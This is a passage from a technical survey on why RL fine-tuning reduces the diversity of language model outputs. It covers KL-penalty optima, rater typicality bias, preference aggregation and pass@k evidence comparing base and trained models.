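Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out this path for a simplified model that chooses one outcome from a fixed list. The model stores an adjustable number z for each outcome and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ), just as a language model does for tokens. Following the steepest increase in average reward changes each number at the rate

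dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where t is training time and r̄ is the model's current average reward. The difference in brackets is the outcome's advantage, aᵢ. The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns from its own samples, so an outcome that comes up twice as often contributes twice as many updates. Two outcomes therefore drift apart at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Suppose outputs A, B and C start with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B are correct and earn 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. But A's logit rises at a rate of 0.06 and B's at only 0.03, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though both earn the same reward. Solving the equation numerically shows that by the time C's probability has fallen to 0.01, A is about four times as likely as B, up from twice as likely at the start.

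When the best rewards are tied, Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective. The advantages shrink as the errors disappear, so A gains on B more and more slowly. If C were correct too, all the advantages would be zero and training would not change the model. A's lead grows without limit in the idealised model, but real training stops after a finite number of steps. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, for instance, lost little variety even without a KL penalty.

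Real training also uses small samples, which adds randomness. In a GRPO group of 16, an answer with probability 0.01 is missing about 85% of the time, and when it is, the correct answers that do appear tend to gain probability at its expense. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO on a short list of outputs, three of them correct, to track every probability. The correct output that started with the highest probability ended up with nearly all of it. When all the outputs started equally likely, a random one of the correct outputs still took over.

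A model's outputs can narrow even after it has found other equally rewarded options. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to move across a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one with 35 routes leading to it and the other with 7. The model found both early in training but ended up at the endpoint with 35 routes almost every time, despite an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the group had reached that endpoint, which cancels the factor pᵢ, the model kept visiting both at similar rates. This is good evidence that frequency-weighted updates caused the collapse, at least in this small problem. Language may contain similar imbalances, since some ideas can be worded in many more ways than others.

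In these toy models, training can adjust each output separately, but the outputs of a real network share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measured this effect in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcing one correct solution to a mathematics problem tends to favour other solutions that use the same method, and has a weak or negative effect on solutions that use a different one. Solutions therefore compete mainly with those that use other methods, and a model can lose a method while still varying its wording.

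### The best distribution under a KL penalty

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The square bracket acts as an adjusted reward, which falls as an output becomes more likely than it was in the reference model. This counteracts A's growing lead over B. To find where the opposing effects balance, write r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) and combine the two terms:

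J = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so any change to the model that raises J also lowers KL(π ‖ π*). J is highest only when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero. Reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence to a fixed target.

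The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similarly short proof and notes that physicists know π* as the Boltzmann distribution. It adds that control theorists derived the result before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and Perez interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also separate choosing a target from approximating it, a distinction that matters for diagnosing a loss of variety.

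### Unequal and equal rewards

The reference probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but C is now only slightly worse than the others, with rewards of 1.0 for A and B and 0.9 for C. The table shows the optimum for three values of β. The last column is the effective number of choices, the inverse of the collision probability.

| | A | B | C | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
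| β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 2.1 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.000005 | 1.8 |

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z and explains the pattern:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two main conclusions from this ratio. One is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. C's reward is 0.1 lower than A's, which makes C 2.7 times less likely relative to A at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times less likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. These factors depend on the size of β relative to the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing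 β by ten.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.1 means that raters choose A over C only about 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.01, the optimum therefore almost eliminates C, even though raters would pick it over A nearly half the time.

If A and B earn equal rewards, the rewards cancel in the ratio, so A remains twice as likely as B whatever the value of β. Likewise, if the reference model uses one correct method a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal model, and lowering β does not change that ratio. If raters also prefer familiar outputs, the common method would earn a higher reward and its lead would grow.

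When a rare output is better than a common one, β determines which of them dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which one output earned a reward of 0.75 and another earned 1.0, but the first was nearly seven times as likely in the reference model. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13 and that the better output is more likely below that value. In the simulation, the better output became the more likely one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Lowering β can therefore increase variety at first, but lowering it further makes the better output dominate.

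The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every error earns 0, a small positive β makes the optimum almost the same as the reference model with its errors removed. The correct answers keep their relative proportions, so they aren't evenly spread, but they are as varied as before.

Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus would make A and B equally likely, because the optimum would then depend only on the rewards. C would still be exponentially less likely. The bonus also applies to every possible string of tokens, including nonsense, and Lochab and colleagues warn that it can shift probability to wrong answers.

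### Would forward KL preserve more?

Reverse KL has a reputation for mode-seeking, so several researchers have proposed penalising the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the reverse penalty as a primary cause of diversity collapse. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a forward penalty lets training reach good outputs that are rare in the reference model.

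GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the shape of the target distribution matters more than the direction of the KL divergence for large generative models, because these models come close to being flexible enough to match their target. A model that can reproduce the target exactly can bring either divergence to zero, reaching the same distribution both ways. The usual intuition that direction matters comes from models too simple to do this. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL favours covering one peak closely, while forward KL favours a wide curve over both.

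Changing the penalty also changes the target. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective, so the benefit of adding probability must be the same everywhere. With a forward penalty, that benefit is r(y) + β · π_ref(y) / π(y). Setting it equal to a constant Λ gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ lies just above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-output example, the result is about 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05 at β = 0.1, and 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 at β = 0.01. C now survives at almost 1%, compared with five in a million under the reverse penalty. So the forward penalty does give weaker outputs more protection. But A is still twice as likely as B, and C still dwindles as β falls, roughly in proportion to it. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, maximising this objective is not equivalent to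 minimising a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the mode-covering intuition does not automatically carry over.

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show that whether a model keeps an old behaviour depends heavily on the training target. They analyse a model that has an old behaviour, with probability w, and a new one. If the training examples show only the new behaviour and the two do not overlap, the forward KL divergence contains the term log(1 / (1 − w)), which is smallest at w = 0, so training erases the old behaviour. Training with reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour 30% of the time brings w to 30%. Here reverse KL keeps the old mode and forward KL loses it, even though reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering.

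The experiments seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that a model trained with forward KL solved problems in several styles, while one trained with reverse KL used a single style. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. They tried a range of β values with an ordinary KL penalty, and all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. A forward KL penalty did not solve the problem.

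Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Li and colleagues sort the prompts by difficulty and apply no penalty to the hard ones. On prompts that the starting model already answers almost perfectly, they use no reward and train the model to keep assigning high probability to answers sampled from the starting model. This resembles SFT on the model's own earlier answers, and they call it rehearsal. Their result is good evidence that rehearsal preserves variety, but it does not isolate the effect of reversing the penalty.

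### How close does training get to the optimum?

Two theorems appear to conflict on whether the objective itself causes collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that with a positive β, the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that the optimum gives almost all the probability to the best strategy once its reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. Their result holds for both KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure.

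Both theorems are correct, but they define collapse differently. At β = 0.01, output C still has a positive probability, but the chance of seeing it in a hundred draws is only about 1 in 2,000. The lead that Huang and colleagues require can also be small. Suppose the reference model gives an output one time in ten, and that output leads every alternative by the same amount. Under the reverse penalty, its optimal probability reaches 99% once the lead reaches 6.8 · β. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, a lead of 0.34 would be enough, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means winning only 58% of comparisons. When the best outputs tie, however, there is no lead, and a positive β keeps them all in their original proportions.

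Yet outputs with equal rewards also collapsed in the random-number test. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, and the other collapsed runs must have settled on 2. The optimum cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because it never reverses the starting model's preference when rewards are equal, so training must have overshot or missed the optimum.

One likely reason is that a small β leaves the objective nearly flat. In the three-output example at β = 0.01, the best possible value of J is about 0.999, and a model that always answers A reaches 0.995. Sampling noise and early leads can easily outweigh a difference this small. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) similarly argues that as β shrinks, the reward term dominates the updates, and training pushes the model harder toward high reward even when the target is diverse. Reasoning models trained without the penalty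 (β = 0) have no safeguard against this. The formula for π* does not describe their objective, and the account of growing leads is more relevant.

Training can also stop well short of a narrow optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train a small Qwen chat model on real users' prompts, then collected ten answers to each test prompt. GRPO raised the average training reward from 10.9 to 14.8. On that scale, the rewards for different answers to the same prompt probably differed enough that the optimum at a small β would be close to a single answer. But the number of distinct answers out of ten hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and an embedding-based measure of diversity fell only from 0.220 to 0.193. Imperfect training may also explain why, surprisingly, a larger β lowered per-prompt diversity in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

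Errors in the reward directly affect the target. If raters like A and C equally but the reward model scores C 0.1 too low, the optimum at β = 0.01 removes C as thoroughly as if raters liked it less. The penalty offers limited protection against such errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same distance from the reference model, training with an explicit KL penalty gives a higher reward-model score than training without one, but no more of the quality that the score is meant to measure.

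The reference model also limits variety, because the formula multiplies that model's probabilities. Under the reverse penalty, an output the reference model cannot produce stays at zero probability, and a rare one stays rare unless it earns a higher reward than common ones. Feedback that scores all good outputs equally therefore gives no incentive to restore variety that SFT has already removed, as it had in Olmo 3's Think line. To restore it, developers would have to reward rare good outputs more or start from a more varied model.

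## Do human preferences themselves favour the familiar?

Under a KL penalty, equally good outputs keep their original proportions only if they earn equal rewards, which human feedback may not give them. Raters may share a preference for familiar text, which would raise the rewards of outputs that the reference model already makes likely. Raters also disagree, and a reward model that merges their choices into one score may favour some tastes over others. Either effect would make a model's outputs less diverse even if training reached the optimum.

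### A bonus for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias". They draw on findings from psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, to find easily processed statements more truthful, and to accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe. They therefore expect raters to favour conventional text even when an unconventional answer is just as good.

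The next premise is that a base model's log-probability can stand in for familiarity, because base training teaches a model which text is common. Zhang and colleagues then write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. When this reward goes into the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the noise cancels and the bonus becomes an extra power of the reference probability:

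π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last premise is that many prompts have a large set of answers with the same true quality, as requests for jokes and stories often do. Within such a set, training changes the answers' relative probabilities only by raising them to the power γ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, so if one answer starts twice as likely as another equally good one, it ends 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. Without the bonus, the ratio would have stayed the same. If apple, banana and cherry are equally good and start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they end at about 98.5%, 1.5% and 0.002%, and the effective number of choices falls from 2.2 to 1.03.

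Collecting more comparisons would not help. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' bias.

### Do raters show this bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the answer with the higher log-probability under a base model more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a predicted chance of being rated more helpful 17 to 19 percentage points higher than an answer one standard deviation less typical. Over all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

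They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker because it doesn't control for correctness, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones. GPT-4 also labelled one of the four datasets, so the results don't reflect only human taste.

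The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, but it is less clear that they favour them because they are familiar. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and tone, and an improbable answer may be awkward as well as unusual. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. If HelpSteer contains many answers from the improbable end, a positive α may partly reflect a dislike of clumsy writing.

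Length is another possible explanation. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that short texts can look unpredictable because the first few tokens are the hardest to predict. The one-word story "Silence", scored without its prompt, had 6.2 nats (natural-log units) of surprise per token, while ordinary stories scored with their prompts averaged about 2. Including the prompt reduces this problem but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues' regression has no term for length, so raters who like fuller answers could produce a positive α without preferring familiar text.

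People can also prefer an answer that they find less typical of human writing. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Asking both questions on one screen may have influenced these judgments, and a person's sense of what is human-like is not the same measure as a base model's log-probability. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that raters mainly reward text that resembles what people usually write.

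### From tokens to whole answers

Even if the estimate of α is right, it cannot be used directly in the formula for γ. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, while the regression used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the sum. At β = 0.1 this makes γ about 1.06, not 6.7, and two answers whose probabilities started at a ratio of 2 to 1 end at about 2.1 to 1.

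The bias can still matter between styles that differ clearly in typicality. In the correctness-matched pairs, a lead of one standard deviation in average log-probability under Llama multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42. The optimum raises this factor to the power 1/β, which at β = 0.1 gives 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. So if a model initially used a familiar and an unfamiliar style equally often, and their answers differed by one standard deviation, the familiar style would end up about 33 times as common.

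Summing log-probabilities rather than averaging them also changes which answers the bias favours, because a longer answer nearly always has a lower total. A bonus for the total would therefore favour very short answers, whereas Kirk and colleagues observed that RLHF tends to make answers to instructions longer. Raters' liking for length may outweigh such a bonus, but a bonus based on the average fits both the test and the behaviour of real models better.

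The derivation also assumes that the same model defines familiarity and appears in the KL penalty. Feedback training usually starts from an SFT model, however, while the test used base models. The bonus would then multiply the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, pulling outputs towards text to which the base model assigns high probability. If SFT had moved the model away from common text, this pull could partly reverse that change and, in some cases, widen the distribution.

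### How a 60/40 split becomes near-unanimity

Disagreement among raters can narrow a model without any shared taste for the familiar. Suppose a model writes rhymed poems half the time and free verse the other half, and 60% of raters prefer rhyme. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, rhyme's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Because the optimum divides this lead by β before exponentiating it,

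final odds = starting odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the model writes rhyme 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1 the odds of rhyme are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table gives the majority style's final share for three splits when both styles start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer the majority style | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
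| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, meaning that the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that it can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. It can result from a small β or from the reference model, whose imbalances carry over to the optimum. If the reference model in the poetry example wrote rhyme 90% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 would do so 93% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove this dependence on the reference model.

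In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the reference model often gave one of two sampled answers nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem, because long answers have tiny probabilities that depend heavily on length and exact wording, as the researchers partly acknowledge. One answer can be a million times as probable as another even if the model expresses the two underlying views equally often.

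As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, sized so that the optimum is proportional to exp(r) and a 60/40 preference gives 60/40 outputs. On its own this produced unnatural text, so their practical version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. This version brought the models' preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's, reducing the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, the Llama model's outputs became less varied, with entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, falling from 1.05 to 0.79. Its answers also became more than twice as long.

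Whether a model's outputs should match the proportions of raters' preferences depends on how the outputs will be used. If 60% of users prefer rhymed poems, 40% prefer unrhymed ones, and each wants a single poem, a model that cannot tell which style a user likes pleases 60% of users by always writing rhyme. Writing rhyme 60% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Matching makes more sense when a user wants several poems to choose from, or when the model is simulating a survey meant to measure those proportions.

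### What a merged reward ranks highest

With more than two options, combining raters' choices does not always favour the majority's first choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns when a factor missing from its input, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

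Suppose the earlier example also includes prose poems, and 60% of raters rank rhyme first, free verse second and prose poems last, while 40% rank free verse first, prose poems second and rhyme last. Rhyme beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. Free verse beats rhyme 40% of the time and prose poems every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores free verse highest, even though most raters prefer rhyme. Fitting the Bradley-Terry scores gives free verse a lead of about 0.31 over rhyme, so at β = 0.1 a model that began with equal probabilities would choose free verse over rhyme by about 21 to 1. The optimum is as narrow as before, but it now favours free verse, which no rater ranks last.

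The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone who likes rhyme claimed to prefer prose poems to free verse, free verse would fall to 40%, prose poems would score 50%, and rhyme would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information reduces the benefit to each of the 80% who are well off by one unit and gives each of the other 20% twenty units. Average benefit rises by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out. They prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot show which option has the highest average benefit. However, the learned ranking matches average benefit when disagreement acts like random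 noise of the same kind for every option.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign to developers that a hidden factor may be dividing the raters. They tested the method on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method thus detected the conflict without a record of which instructions each rater had followed.

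Developers can then train a model to avoid answers whose score at the bottom of the range is very low. In another version of the method, this reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one from 32.1% to 13.4% on prompts designed to elicit harm, without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. This caution is useful for safety, but in creative writing it could make narrowing worse because it penalises any answer that some raters love and others hate.

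### Minorities and the single reward

When raters belong to distinct groups, a single reward model fits the weighted average of the groups' preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that the model's fit to a group has an unavoidable error, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They call this the impossibility of satisfying diverse preferences with one reward.

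In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. The model's reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. In a larger experiment, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters and varied the ratio between them. With equal groups, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At 10 to 1, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

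Their alternative sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains one reward model for each group, and repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. On one pair of groups, the resulting model beat its starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. Training with a single reward on data split 10 to 1 between the groups gave win rates of 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. These are small tests with simulated raters, and the researchers knew in advance that there were two groups.

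This method does not necessarily increase variety. A review that is both short and positive pleases both groups, so the model can produce only that type. If the two styles are incompatible and each group values only its own, the worst-served group does best when the model writes each style half the time. That holds whether the raters split 60/40 or 99/1, so the method can give 1% of raters half the output.

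### Preferences or the objective?

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to maximising average reward, and say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. Collapse does not require human preferences, since models also collapsed in the random-number test, and Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its diversity before any preference training.

The data still matter, because typicality bias or merging different raters' preferences can make the rewards unequal. The data determine which outputs gain probability, and β in the objective determines how much they gain. At β = 1, for example, an α of 0.5 on whole answers raises a 2 to 1 probability ratio between two answers to only 2.8 to 1. Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias more fundamental than algorithmic causes, but in their formula the effect depends on both.

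The explanations do make different predictions about equally good outputs:

| Cause | Which output gains | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | The one a base model finds most likely | Removing the familiarity bonus from the reward |
| Merged raters | The one with the highest Borda count, even if it starts out rare | Training on one rater's choices at a time |
| Growing early leads | The most common one, or a random one if all start level | Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs |

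Typicality bias and early leads both favour outputs that are already common, so an increase in those outputs is not enough to identify the cause. Repeated runs would help, because chance may favour a different output each time, whereas a bias in the data should keep favouring the same one. Training with several values of β until the probabilities stop changing would provide a more direct check. If typicality bias is the cause, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good outputs should be multiplied by 1 + α/β.

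Researchers could also change the reward. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts a multiple of the base model's log-probability from the score of correct answers, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' bonus. Giving rare answers extra reward should increase variety whatever caused the loss of variety, so an increase would not by itself show that typicality bias was the cause. A stronger test would be to measure α for a particular reward model, subtract exactly that multiple of the log-probability, and see whether equally good answers return to their original proportions.

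Some results fit typicality bias poorly. Nik Khah and Bahreini had successive versions of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write stories for ten prompts, and measured how predictable the stories were to the other family's base model. If preference training rewards generally familiar text, DPO should make stories more predictable, but almost all the change came during SFT, which made the stories 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr. After DPO, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. However, the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT stories to each family's own fully trained model, measured relative to that family's base model. This suggests that DPO moved the models towards a style of their own more than towards text that is predictable to models in general, although a test with ten prompts and two small models is not conclusive.

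The stories about Elias and his lighthouse are a similar case. The words "Elias" and "lighthouse" were rare in Olmo 3's base training data, so a preference for words common in that data does not readily explain the stories. Typicality bias may still have helped the pattern spread once SFT had made it familiar to the model. Testing this would require asking raters to choose between equally well-written stories with and without the lighthouse.

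## Do automatic checks of correctness narrow a model in the same way?

Researchers can use verifiable rewards to test whether narrowing depends on raters' taste. A program that checks only the final answer gives a familiar proof and a strange one the same score, so it has no typicality bias, but training still maximises a reward. At the optimum under a KL penalty, correct answers with equal rewards would keep the same relative probabilities they had in the starting model. If models still lose correct approaches, raters' preferences cannot be the whole explanation.

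Training with automatic checks of correctness does make models more repetitive, at least on the problems they train on. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems at successive checkpoints. Variety in wording, logic and meaning fell steadily under both algorithms, and the solutions to most problems settled into two to four recurring structures. Solutions to new problems stayed more varied. They had no more than two structures for 22% of new problems, compared with 45% of training problems. This difference may help explain why Olmo 3's RL-Zero models lost so little variety on tasks outside their training.

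### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers usually measure the cost of such narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a success:

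pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Suppose a model's usual approach works on half the problems in a test, and only a rare approach works on the other half. The base model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at problems in the first half and 3% of its attempts at problems in the second. Training raises the first figure to 80%, but the model almost stops trying the rare approach, so the second figure falls to 0.1%.

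| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.5% | 97.6% |
| After training | 40% | 54.8% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model does better when each is given six or more. GRPO could plausibly produce this result. In groups of eight attempts, 78% of the groups on the second half contain no success and so provide no training signal, while 94% of those on the first half contain at least one. If a preference for the usual approach carries over between problems, the model will use the rare approach less often, even where it is the only one that works.

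However, pass@k does not measure how many methods a model uses. If both approaches worked on every problem, a model could drop one of them without lowering its pass@k.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained on mathematics with GRPO, which were rewarded only for correctness. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Tests of code and visual mathematics showed the same pattern.

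The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, but missed four that the starting model solved.

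A model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often. On GSM8K, it had a sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems that it solved in less than 5% of attempts. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of its success on GSM8K.

In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set:

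| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In these results, base models do not always score higher at large k. At step 150 the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500 even with 256 attempts, and so were the models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms. The losses grew with further training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new Omni-MATH problems, so late training mainly improved answers to problems the model had already seen. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study that also links diversity collapse to continued training on problems a model has already mastered.

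Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This resembles Kirk and colleagues' surprising finding that a stronger penalty reduced diversity. SFT on solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 improved results at every k. A teacher's examples can therefore increase the number of problems a model can solve, even though such examples made the outputs of Olmo 3's Think line much less varied.

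### Can training go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models. Their evidence is that a base model assigned high average probability per token to its trained version's answers. This test covered only two problems, and an answer can have a high average even if it contains a crucial step that the base model was unlikely to take. In a 1,000-token answer, a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds only 0.007 to the average surprise per token.

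One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that a base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. But *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose scores on competitive programming dropped sharply when training continued with the same settings. Resetting the reference model and the optimiser's stored state restored progress. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps ProRL's gains shrank and performance stalled or began to decline. Another reply concerns the choice and order of problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a training curriculum can extend models' abilities beyond those of their base models.

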